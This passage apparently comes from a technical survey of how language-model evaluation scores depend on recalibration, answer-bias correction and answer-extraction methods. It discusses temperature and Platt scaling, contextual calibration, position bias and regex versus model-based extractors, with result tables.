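| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.031 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3 (with reasoning) | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.270 | 0.028 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Ibis0 (with reasoning) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0 (no reasoning) | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Ibis0 (classifier) | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 0.820 | 0.819 |

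Before recalibration, both frontier models have Brier scores above 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast. After recalibration, both score well below 0.25, and almost all of the improvement is in the reliability term of Murphy's decomposition. AUROC changes in the third decimal place only because the two halves of the question set get slightly different recalibration maps, which can reverse the order of two questions from different halves.

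The models' main fault was that their probabilities were too low. Temperature scaling can't move a forecast across 50%, so the correction needed Platt's intercept. That intercept partly reflects the benchmark, because Igoe and colleagues chose the questions so that half the hypotheses would be true, although the source data are not balanced. For a biologist working where true hypotheses are rarer, the models' original lower probabilities might be more accurate. The researchers also tried telling the models to start from a prior of 50%. This improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse, so stating the base rate in the prompt could not replace fitting a recalibration function.

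Rescaling only some of the models would give a misleading comparison. After Platt scaling, GPT-5.6-Sol has a calibration error of 0.024, lower than the raw figure for any Ibis0 model, even though Igoe and colleagues trained those models to give good probabilities. When the Ibis0 models are rescaled too, two of the three fall below 0.024, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Across all seven models in the study, rescaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 5.1 to 10.9 for the models without that training and 1.3 to 3.1 for those with it. The Ibis0 classifier has the best Brier score with and without rescaling, because its lead comes largely from discrimination.

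Igoe and colleagues call the rescaled figures a bound on what post-processing could achieve. They say the procedure is not deployable, since a laboratory with a new kind of experiment has no labelled outcomes to fit it on. The bound is tight, because the reliability term that remains after scaling is about 0.001 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.002 for Claude Opus 5, so a more flexible map of the same probabilities could add very little. Whether the procedure is deployable depends on the user, however, since the fit used 1,000 labelled questions per area, and a group that has run that many similar experiments could do the same with its own records.

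### Temperature scaling on everyday decisions

Geuter and colleagues used temperature scaling when they tested whether ordinary open models could do the same job as Jev, TypeSafe's closed commercial model for routine decisions such as where to send a support request. Jev receives a description of a situation, a question and a set of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The researchers labelled the options A, B, C and so on, and read off the probability that each open model would produce each letter next.

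Their test set, OpenDecisions, has 2,352 questions of three types: choosing among options, answering yes or no, and picking a level on a graded scale. The headline score is

$$\text{Capability} = \frac{I + C}{2}$$

The ability half, I, is accuracy corrected for guessing, 100 × (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance), with more weight on harder questions. With four options, 85% accuracy gives 80 points. The calibration half, C, is based mainly on 100 × (1 − ECE/0.5), so an ECE of 0.10 also gives 80 points. For graded questions, C also includes the ranked probability score, which penalizes probability more the further it is from the correct level. Each half averages the three question types with equal weight.

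Half of the score therefore measures what temperature scaling corrects. Geuter and colleagues fitted one temperature per question type on a separate set of 3,884 labelled questions. For untrained Gemma 4 31B, the temperatures were 5.96 for choice questions and 7.24 for the other two types. These corrections are very large, since a temperature of 7.24 turns a 99% "yes" into 65%.

| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | Raw | Rescaled |
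|---|---|---|
| Ability: choice | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Ability: yes/no | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Ability: graded scale | 64.5 | 54.1 |
| Calibration: choice | 58.6 | 84.0 |
| Calibration: yes/no | 79.7 | 90.5 |
| Calibration: graded scale | 72.9 | 87.6 |
| Capability | 72.9 | 79.6 |

The gain of 6.7 points is the net result of a 17-point rise in the calibration half and a 3.5-point fall in the ability half. All of the fall comes from the graded questions, where the scorer uses the expected level, meaning the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities. A high temperature pulls this average toward the middle of the scale, even though temperature scaling never changes the most probable answer.

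Suppose the right answer is level 5 of 5, and the model gives levels 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 90%. The expected level is 4.83. After scaling with T = 7.24, the probabilities are about 16%, 16%, 18%, 21% and 30%. Level 5 is still the most probable, but the expected level is now 3.32. It fell because the evaluator combined two rules that interfere with each other, not because the model became worse at grading. This combination lowered Gemma's Capability by 1.7 points.

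Temperature scaling also changed the ranking of the models that hadn't been trained for the task. On raw probabilities, Qwen3.6-27B led Gemma 4 31B by 78.2 to 72.9. After rescaling, Gemma 4 31B led by 79.6 to 79.0. Gemma 4 12B gained the most, rising from 65.4 to 75.4. As in the biology study, a model trained for the task needed less correction. For the first version of the researchers' fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B, the fitted temperatures were between 1.25 and 1.47, and rescaling added 2.5 points.

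Geuter and colleagues conclude that open models match Jev, which scores 80.1, without additional training. For Gemma this is true only with the fitted temperatures, since its raw score is more than seven points lower. The claim is still reasonable as a description of what a user could get, because the temperatures are just three numbers that did not come from the test questions, and anyone who runs the open model can apply them. This makes the OpenDecisions figures closer to practical use than the EDB-Bio ones, for which each map came from the other half of the test set.

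### Temperatures that do not transfer

Fitting the temperature on other questions keeps the test answers out of the fit, but the temperature may then be wrong for the test. Geuter and colleagues also ran their procedure on Jev, and its Capability on OpenDecisions fell from 80.1 to 78.8. Jev had looked overconfident on the fitting questions, with temperatures of 1.73 for choice questions and 2.37 for graded questions. Part of the drop may come from the expected-level rule, which penalizes any temperature above 1 on graded questions.

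Errors in the other direction were also harmful. For two fine-tuned Qwen models, many of the fitted temperatures were below 1, which makes forecasts more confident. Using them lowered the smaller model's score from 66.6 to 64.6 and the larger one's from 81.2 to 81.0. Geuter and colleagues then decided never to use a temperature below 1. Mattei and Loureiro recommend the same limit for small fitting sets, so the rule is sensible, but here the researchers justified it by scores on the test set, which means that the test set helped to choose the transform. (They also report whichever of a rival system's two scores is higher, another choice that depends on the test set.)

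The problem also occurs outside OpenDecisions. On six public datasets, fitting a single temperature on validation questions raised the average ECE of untrained Qwen3.6-27B from 0.065 to 0.089, but lowered that of Qwen3.5-4B from 0.109 to 0.096. An evaluator who saw only the fitting data would have expected an improvement in both cases.

EDB-Bio contains more encouraging evidence, though from training rather than from a fitted map. Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 classifier on two of their three areas and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in the reliability term that training on all three areas gives, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. The model had learned a suitable scale for its probabilities but not the biology needed to rank hypotheses in the new area. However, all three areas have the same 50% base rate, which Igoe and colleagues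 acknowledge may explain why calibration carried over. When the base rate changes, as when Model A moved to a set with only 20% true statements, a map that helped on the original set can do harm on the new one.

Work on image classifiers suggests that such changes are hard to prepare for. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Recent recalibration methods designed for shifted data did not reliably beat simpler ones. Adding a few unrelated images to the fitting set helped under shift, but improvements under shift often made calibration worse on data like the original. No single fitted map was best for both, so the evaluator has to decide which population the score should describe. Whether adding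 unrelated data would also work for language models is an open question.

### Errors that differ by type of question

Temperature scaling can also fail when the fitting and test questions come from the same source. It corrects the average error at each confidence level, and that average may not match the error on any actual group of questions.

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer. Half the questions are about spelling, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about dates, where it is right 60% of the time. Overall it is right 75% of the time, so the fitted temperature is 2, which turns 90% into 75%. The overall ECE falls from 0.15 to zero and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. But confidence on the spelling questions was perfectly calibrated before and is now 15 points too low, so their Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.1125. Confidence on the date questions is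 still 15 points too high. A user who asks only about spelling would be better off with the raw model, despite its worse overall score.

OpenDecisions shows this happening. The fitted temperatures raised untrained Gemma's Capability in eight of the 11 groups of questions, by as much as 10.2 points on questions that combine several policy rules. On pairs of questions that differ by a negation, rescaling lowered Gemma's perfect raw score to 94.3. The largest loss was on 35 questions with exactly known answer probabilities, where the score fell from 76.3 to 52.5. The size of that loss is imprecise with so few questions, but it matters because these questions directly test whether a model can state the right probability.

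Claude Opus 5 needed very different corrections in the three areas of EDB-Bio. Platt scaling improved its Brier score from 0.338 to 0.223 on drug effects and from 0.292 to 0.179 on gene dependency, but only from 0.202 to 0.197 on genetic variants, where its raw probabilities were already fairly good. Igoe and colleagues fitted a separate map for each area. A single map would have been a compromise between the large corrections needed in two areas and the very small one needed in the third.

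The relevant groups may also be subsets of a single dataset. Delaunay tested small decision models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. In one kind of pair, the first sentence contains the second word for word but does not imply it, as with "If the doctor slept, the nurse left" and "The doctor slept". Two models with fewer than a billion parameters got only 16% to 21% of these pairs right, though they handled the other kinds reasonably well, and their ECE on the whole set rose to about 0.18. A temperature fitted on HANS would lower confidence on every pair, including the kinds the models handle well, and would not correct their wrong answers on this kind.

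These groups are already labelled, so an evaluator could fit a map for each. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for unlabelled groups. Their method calculates the gap between outcome and confidence for each question, learns to place questions with similar gaps near one another, and averages the gaps within each neighbourhood. They used held-out questions to check whether the resulting groups were real. In 18 of the 48 combinations of 12 pretrained models and four benchmarks, the worst group's calibration error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That group contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, the variation between groups grew with model size.

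Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both improved overall calibration in that study, but they often worsened it for questions on which the model had been well calibrated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's correction, which varies with the question, reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident groups without this side effect. It uses the content of the question as well as the model's probability, so the corrected score measures a forecast that combines the model's probabilities with a second model's estimate of when they are reliable, rather than just the model's probabilities on a better scale.

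## Removing a model's preference for certain answers

Temperature scaling changes how confident a model is in its most probable answer, but not which answer is most probable. Debiasing can change the answer, so it affects accuracy as well as calibration. Debiasing methods differ mainly in how they estimate the model's preference for an answer such as "positive" or option A.

### Reading an answer from probabilities

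An evaluator who reads a multiple-choice answer from a model's probabilities can either score the full text of each option as a continuation of the question, or list the options with letters in the prompt and compare the logits of those letters. The second method applies the softmax only to the permitted letters, so their probabilities sum to 1 even when the model puts most of its probability on other tokens. This rarely matters with a suitable prompt. Geuter and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B put 99.99% of its next-token probability on the letters. The pretrained version, which was never trained on the markers of a chat prompt, put 0.13% on the letters when given such a prompt. Its Capability was 37.2 with that prompt and 64.0 with a plain one.

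Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, describe a worse failure. They showed models a reading question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as replies. Three Qwen3 models started by answering the reading question instead. They gave the five numbers almost no probability, and the forecasts computed from those probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.49. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", AUROC rose to 0.62. Debiasing could not have fixed the original problem, because it only moves probability among the permitted answers. Low probability on the permitted answers is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the method has failed. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" also received almost no probability, yet comparing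 the two separated right trivia answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86.

### Dividing by the answer to an empty question

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among the solved examples in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in its training text. On a dataset with equal numbers of items from 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Swapping the order of two solved examples reduced the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 on film reviews from 88.5% to 51.3%.

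Their remedy is contextual calibration. The name refers to zeroing an instrument, like a weighing scale, and the method does not compare probabilities with observed frequencies. It has three steps:

1. Keep the prompt and its solved examples, but replace the item to be judged with a content-free string such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each answer, $p^{\text{cf}}_k$.
3. For each real item, divide each answer's probability by its content-free probability and choose the largest result.

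Zhao and colleagues write the scores as $Wp + b$, with $W = \text{diag}(p^{\text{cf}})^{-1}$ and $b = 0$. Rescaled to sum to one, they are

$$q_k = \frac{p_k / p^{\text{cf}}_k}{\sum_j p_j / p^{\text{cf}}_j}$$

Suppose a model gives the dummy input "N/A" a 70% probability of being positive and 30% of being negative, and gives a review 60% and 40%. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.857 and 0.40/0.30 = 1.333, which rescale to 39% and 61%, so the answer changes from positive to negative. With two answers, this is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.847, except that the intercept b comes from the dummy input instead of labelled answers. Reviews stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but the raw probability needed to call a review positive rises from 50% to 70%.

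The gains on GPT-3 were large. On news topics, with no solved examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9% and the 2.7-billion version's from 44.7% to 63.2%. The small model was slightly ahead on raw scores, but the large one was ahead by 10.7 points after correction. Zhao and colleagues also compare corrected small models with uncorrected large ones. Here that comparison puts the small model ahead by 19.3 points, a lead that reflects the correction more than the models. The large model's corrected accuracy on news topics came close to that of the best multipliers they could fit using labelled answers. This is good evidence that the model already had the ability to classify news, since the dummy input contains no information about news.

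However, a dummy input may not isolate the model's preference. In one film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% uncorrected, 69.1% with "the" as the dummy and 79.4% with "the man.", so an evaluator who tries several dummies and keeps the one with the highest accuracy is using the answer key. Zhao and colleagues averaged three dummies because that worked best on the news-topic test, then used the same three everywhere else. A dummy can also carry meaning in some tasks. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of tasks that pair a question with a sentence. When both are replaced with "N/A", the two texts match, so the model favors "entailment". Dividing by that preference then penalizes "entailment" on every real item.

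Even with a perfect dummy input, the evaluator must still decide what the model should answer when it has no evidence. Contextual calibration assumes that all answers are then equally likely. Suppose 70% of the reviews on a website are positive and the model's probabilities are exactly right for that website. The model gives an empty review a 70% chance of being positive, which is the correct base rate, and 60% of the reviews it rates at 60% are positive. The correction labels all the reviews rated at 60% as negative, so accuracy on them falls from 60% to 40%. In a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, only 39% of the reviews with that rating would be positive, and the same correction would raise accuracy on them from 39% to 61%.

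Both the film-review set and the 14-topic set are balanced in this way, so some of the gains there may come from an assumption that happens to fit the test. That part of the gain is competence the evaluator added, unless users also know that their cases are balanced. An evaluator who shifts the cutoff until half the answers are positive uses the same knowledge more directly.

### Options with unequal wording

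When the evaluator scores the full text of each option, common phrases have an advantage. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that a model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer. For example, a model asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water may favour "bathtub". If the options include "whirlpool bath" but not "bathtub", "whirlpool bath" has little probability left and can lose to "puddle".

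Their score divides an option's probability after the question, x, by its probability after a short generic prompt such as "? the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it measures how much more likely the question makes the phrase. Suppose the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from 0.00001 to 0.001 and that of "cup" from 0.005 to 0.01. The ratios are 100 and 2, so "whirlpool bath" scores higher even though "cup" is ten times as probable with the question.

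A simpler correction deals only with length. Every extra token multiplies an option's probability by another number below one, so long options tend to lose. Length-normalized scoring uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

No scoring rule was best on every benchmark. These are the accuracies that Holtzman and colleagues report for the largest GPT-3, in percent:

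| Benchmark | Question left out | Raw probability | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Choosing the best column for each benchmark after seeing the results would again use the answer key. The HellaSwag row also shows a drawback of PMI. Holtzman and colleagues explain that many of HellaSwag's wrong options are strange in themselves, so an option's probability without the question is evidence of whether it is correct, and PMI divides that probability out.

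To test their explanation, they rewrote a cause-and-effect benchmark so that the options came first and the model scored the same sentence after each one. Raw, length-normalized and PMI scoring then gave identical accuracies, which they take as evidence that competition between wordings had been holding the raw scores down. But the three rules had to agree, because they can rank options differently only when the continuations differ. Comparing raw accuracy before and after the rewrite is more informative. It rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. The rewritten sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some improvement, but the evidence for their explanation is weaker than the evidence that PMI often helps.

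Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, found that superficial features of the options can affect both raw and length-normalized scores. They propose scoring each option by how much the question changes its probability, and this score stayed stable when they modified the options. But answering correctly without the question can reflect ability. Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, report that reasoning models shown only the options sometimes infer the missing question. A score that removes everything the options reveal on their own would also remove credit for that inference.

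### Adding or averaging the token scores

The choice between summing and averaging a label's token log-probabilities also affects calibration. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) had 7-billion-parameter models label sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. They ran each model at three levels of numerical precision, two of them quantized (with weights stored in fewer bits to save memory). The label names are three to five tokens long. If "RESULTS" has three tokens with a total log-probability of −3 and "CONCLUSIONS" has five with a total of −4, applying softmax to the sums gives "RESULTS" 73% and "CONCLUSIONS" 27%. Applying it to the averages, −1 and −0.8, gives 45% and 55%.

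| Average ECE over six conditions | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.097 | 0.290 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.096 |

The two models swap places, although neither model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 points in any condition. Their ranking on Brier score and log loss also reverses. Rasmussen and Qin suggest a partial explanation that they did not test. If every label had four tokens, averaging would be the same as temperature scaling with T = 4, so averaging applies a temperature of roughly three to five to both models. The temperatures they fitted to the summed scores were 2.2 to 4.6 for Mistral-Instruct and 1.25 to 1.67 for BioMistral. Averaging would therefore scale Mistral-Instruct's scores by about the right amount and BioMistral's by far too much.

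Their own figures support this. On a separate sample of 200 sentences, fitting temperatures to the summed scores lowered the average ECE from 0.280 to 0.081 for Mistral-Instruct and from 0.140 to 0.082 for BioMistral. Most of the difference between the models seems to come from the scale of their scores, though the sample is small and the researchers had chosen their prompts using sentences from the test data. An evaluator who averages token scores has in effect picked a temperature without looking at any data, and that temperature will suit some models better than others.

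### Preferences for letters and positions

Listing the options in the prompt largely removes the problem of wording. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that models put nearly all their probability on the listed answers after seeing one solved example in that format. But models also prefer some letters over others. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. The accuracy of llama-30B was 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% when every right answer was at A, and 41.2% when every right answer was at D.

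A model that favors A might prefer the letter or the position, since A normally comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues compared how often gpt-3.5-turbo chose the right answer when it was labeled with each letter. The standard deviation of these rates was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the labels so that, for example, B could come first, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the labels. The letter mattered most for that model, but some others also clearly preferred certain positions.

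*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the answer-moving test on newer models. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the right answer.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Largest gap in four other languages, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
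| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step answers both reduce the bias. The evidence for model size is weaker, because the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 has a wider gap than the 32-billion one when answering directly. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no bias. Debiasing therefore still matters for some languages and when a model picks a letter without reasoning first, but it matters much less for a reasoning model tested in English. The gap also overstates how much debiasing could add to a score. When the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, the ordinary score already averages the good positions with the bad.

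### Estimating the lean or averaging it away

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a fixed preference for the letter times the model's belief in the option attached to it. The evaluator takes a small share of the questions, say 5%, and asks each one in n rotated orders, so that every letter is attached to every option once. Averaging a letter's log-probability over the rotations cancels the options' contributions and leaves the preference:

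$$\text{prior}_i = \text{softmax}_i\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \ln P_r(\text{letter } i)\right)$$

The evaluator averages these priors over the sampled questions. It then asks every other question once, divides each letter's probability by that letter's average prior, and rescales, as in the film-review example.

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y, and the model gives the label A a probability of 80% when it marks X and 60% when it marks Y. The formula then gives a prior of 71% for A. Dividing the model's probabilities by the priors and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives X a probability of 62%. If 5% of four-option questions are asked in four orders and the rest are asked once, the procedure takes an average of 1.15 calls per question.

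PriDe also assumes that letters should be equally likely, but this is much safer than assuming that half of reviews are positive. Shuffling the options makes it true for any subject, and both evaluators and users can do this. The method needs no labels, and it mostly changed answers the model had little confidence in, usually to the model's second choice. More of these changes were from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so the gain seems to reflect competence the model already had. The method's main weakness is its assumption that the model's preference is fixed. Zheng and colleagues found that a preference estimated on one subject carried over reasonably well to others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. But llama-30B avoided C with no solved examples in the prompt and favoured it with five, so an evaluator who changes the prompt needs a new estimate.

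Averaging over orders does not need a fixed preference. The evaluator asks every question in several orders and averages the probability that each option receives:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} P_r(\text{letter attached to } o)$$

In the two-option example, X averages (80% + 40%)/2 = 60%. With four options, the evaluator must call the model four times to cover the rotations or 24 times to cover every possible order.

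The extra calls needed for order averaging can improve the answer even if there is no bias to remove. Suppose a model with no preference for any letter gets each of the three rotations of a three-option question right 60% of the time, independently. At least two of its three answers will then be right 64.8% of the time. Zheng and colleagues compare order averaging to a mixture of experts for this reason, and found that it changed even confident answers and made the probabilities flatter. The ability comes from the model and not from the answer key, but the score is for a system that makes several calls per question, so it applies to users who will pay for those calls.

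Yes/no questions are harder to correct by reordering. Huang (2026) notes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the verdict, the answer word and the printed position coincide in such questions. If a model approves of something when asked "do you approve?" but is no less opposed to it when asked "do you oppose?", one flipped question can't show which of the three it prefers.

The easiest way to make answers independent of option order is to sort the options alphabetically before building the prompt, so that every original order produces the same prompt and therefore the same answer. Geuter and colleagues found that, without sorting, their trained Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer on about 6% of choice and yes/no questions when they reversed the options. Across seven public datasets, accuracy changed by +1.0 points when they sorted only at test time and by −0.4 when they also sorted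 during training, both well within the noise.

Sorting the answer options makes a model consistent but not impartial. If the model still leans toward A, "approve" will have an advantage over "reject" because sorting always makes it option A, and asking again in a different order will no longer reveal the bias.

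## Extracting the answer from the text

Debiasing works on probabilities for options that the evaluator has listed. When a model writes out its reasoning instead, the evaluator has to find the answer in the text and compare it with the key. An extractor can fail by missing a right answer or by crediting a wrong one. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's replies reach the right answer. If the extractor misses a share $m$ of those and credits a share $f$ of the others, then

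$$\text{score} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

A higher score doesn't show that an extractor is better. For a model that is right 80% of the time, an extractor that misses 10% of the right answers and credits 5% of the wrong ones gives a score of 73% and misjudges 9% of replies. One that credits every right answer but also half of the wrong ones gives a score of 90% and misjudges 10%.

### Fixed patterns

Suppose a model answers the baker problem, whose key is 18, with `3 × 6 = 18. The answer is **18 rolls**, or 1.5 dozen.` A strict pattern that requires a number straight after "The answer is" finds no match, because the asterisks that mark bold type come first. A rule that takes the last number returns 1.5. A rule that takes the number after an equals sign returns 18, but in a longer calculation it could easily return an intermediate result.

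Verma measured how much the choice of extractor matters. Qwen3-8B answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once, with a limit of 512 tokens, and Verma applied three extractors to the same text.

| Extractor | Answers marked right | Accuracy | What Verma observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% | Found some final values that came after the marker |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% | Missed answers that were not at the marker |
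| Phrases such as "answer is", or a closing equals sign, with the last number as a fallback | 720 | 54.59% | Sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic |

The range of 35.8 points comes entirely from the extractors. Verma does not claim that any of the three is correct in general. But a number extracted by mistake rarely matches the answer key, so the highest score on these problems is probably the closest to the truth. That reasoning is much weaker for multiple-choice questions with four options, because a letter extracted by mistake matches the key about a quarter of the time.

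Wrong credit also occurs with numeric answers. In one example from *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), a study of how models acquire mathematical skills during training, the correct answer was 2 and the model replied, "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls". The parser extracted 2, although the model's answer was clearly 9. The researchers saw only a handful of such cases across all their models.

Many evaluators try several patterns in order, starting with the most reliable. The extractor in *SEPAL* (2026), a paper on getting several models to work together, first removes the model's private reasoning. It then looks for an explicit final answer near the end, and only after that for weaker signs. If several phrases match the same pattern, it takes the last one, and if nothing matches, it marks the reply as invalid. Its test suite includes explanations that mention "yes" or "no" in passing,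 to check that the extractor ignores those words.

The yes/no rule was still too narrow, because it didn't accept replies such as "A: Yes". The researchers corrected the extractor that all their methods shared and re-scored every affected stored reply, without generating new ones. This is a good way to handle an extractor bug, since fixing it for only one method would have biased the comparison.

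### Five models and five extractors

Extraction errors would matter less if they lowered every model's score equally. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested this with five reasoning models and five extractors on MMLU. Two extractors came from lm-evaluation-harness, two were broader versions that the researchers wrote, and one required an extra instruction in the prompt about the format of the answer. (The scores for that last extractor therefore come from different replies.)

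The ranking of the models changed with the extractor. With the strict pattern, Qwen3-8B came first, ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. With a broader list of phrases, the order was 14B, 32B, 8B. Some of the errors were specific to multiple-choice questions. One extractor took the letter C from a unit of measurement as the model's answer. On questions that ask which option is *not* correct, extractors could mistake a correct option that the model had mentioned for its answer.

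The differences on GSM8K were larger. These are the accuracies in percent for three of the models:

| Extractor | Qwen3-32B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Flexible pattern | 33.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Broader list of phrases | 89.6 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Format instruction in the prompt | 93.5 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| Answer Regeneration | 95.0 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

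R1-Qwen3-8B scores 51.8 points higher than Qwen3-32B when the flexible pattern is used to extract answers, but 3.9 points lower with Answer Regeneration, the researchers' own method. A score of 3.3% is clearly implausible as a measure of Qwen3-32B's mathematical ability, but 33.3% is believable enough that an evaluator who had tested only that model might have published it.

Scoring can fail when the evaluator extracts the answer or when it compares that answer with the key. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately for 36 models on 15 benchmarks. They told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer, searched for that phrase, and compared what followed with the key. To determine whether each answer was actually correct, they used a large language model that saw the key. People checked 3,212 of its verdicts and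 agreed with 97.5% of them.

| Model and type of task | Error in accuracy (points) | From finding the answer | From comparing it | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |

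Llama-3 70B often left out the phrase. Gemma-3 27B almost always included it, but according to Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, such models often added text that the comparison couldn't accept. Gemma-3 4B's score was nearly right, but it rose six places because the method underrated other models. Larger models made fewer format errors on the whole, but Llama-3 70B was an exception, so evaluators can't rely on size to prevent these errors.

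### Asking a language model to find the answer

A language model used to extract answers can recognize them in almost any wording, but it can also answer the question itself. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) tried using ChatGPT to extract answers. When the researchers presented the question and the tested model's reply as earlier messages in a chat, ChatGPT sometimes gave its own answer. They then quoted the exchange instead and told ChatGPT to respond with "None" if the reply contained no letter, but some extracted letters still differed from what the tested model had written.

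The clearest case of added competence is an extractor that answers questions the model left unanswered. If a weak model gives no answer to 20% of the questions and the extractor answers 80% of those correctly, the extractor adds 16 percentage points to the model's score.

Later evaluators have written stricter instructions. The extractor in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) must record the model's answer, whether or not it is true, without filling in missing information or fixing mistakes. If the model corrects itself, the extractor records the final conclusion. But the extractor still sees the original prompt, so these rules work only if it follows them.

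An evaluator can check that extracted answers match the original replies. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal reasoning, used GPT-4o to compare 100 extracted answers with the replies they came from, and GPT-4o flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten others and found one ambiguous case and one clear error, in which the extractor missed a change the model made partway through its reply. The researchers conclude that extraction was 98–99% accurate, which seems plausible, though no person reviewed the other 85.

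Some evaluators use a model to extract answers only where a pattern has failed. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, Llama-3 70B re-extracted the answer to every problem that the first parser had marked wrong. As the researchers point out, this can only raise a score. It corrects missed answers and leaves wrongly credited ones in place. Wrong credit from the second pass helps weak models most, since more of their replies are regraded. If the second pass credits 3% of wrong replies by mistake, a model at 40% gains 1.8 points and a model at 90% gains 0.3. The researchers found very few such mistakes, so the effect in their study was probably negligible.

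### Letting the model state its answer again

Jo and colleagues propose a remedy called Answer Regeneration, in which the model that wrote the reply also extracts the answer. The evaluator sends the model the original prompt and the model's reply, followed by "Answer:", with reasoning mode switched off. For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can then compare the probabilities of the options. For other questions, the new reply is short enough for a simple pattern to extract the answer.

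On MMLU, this raised every model's score 1.2 to 5.0 points above the highest score that any of the five extractors had given it. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which Jo and colleagues take as a sign that the new scores are more accurate. That is weak evidence, because an evaluator who prefers whichever extractor gives the expected ranking will never discover an unexpected ranking.

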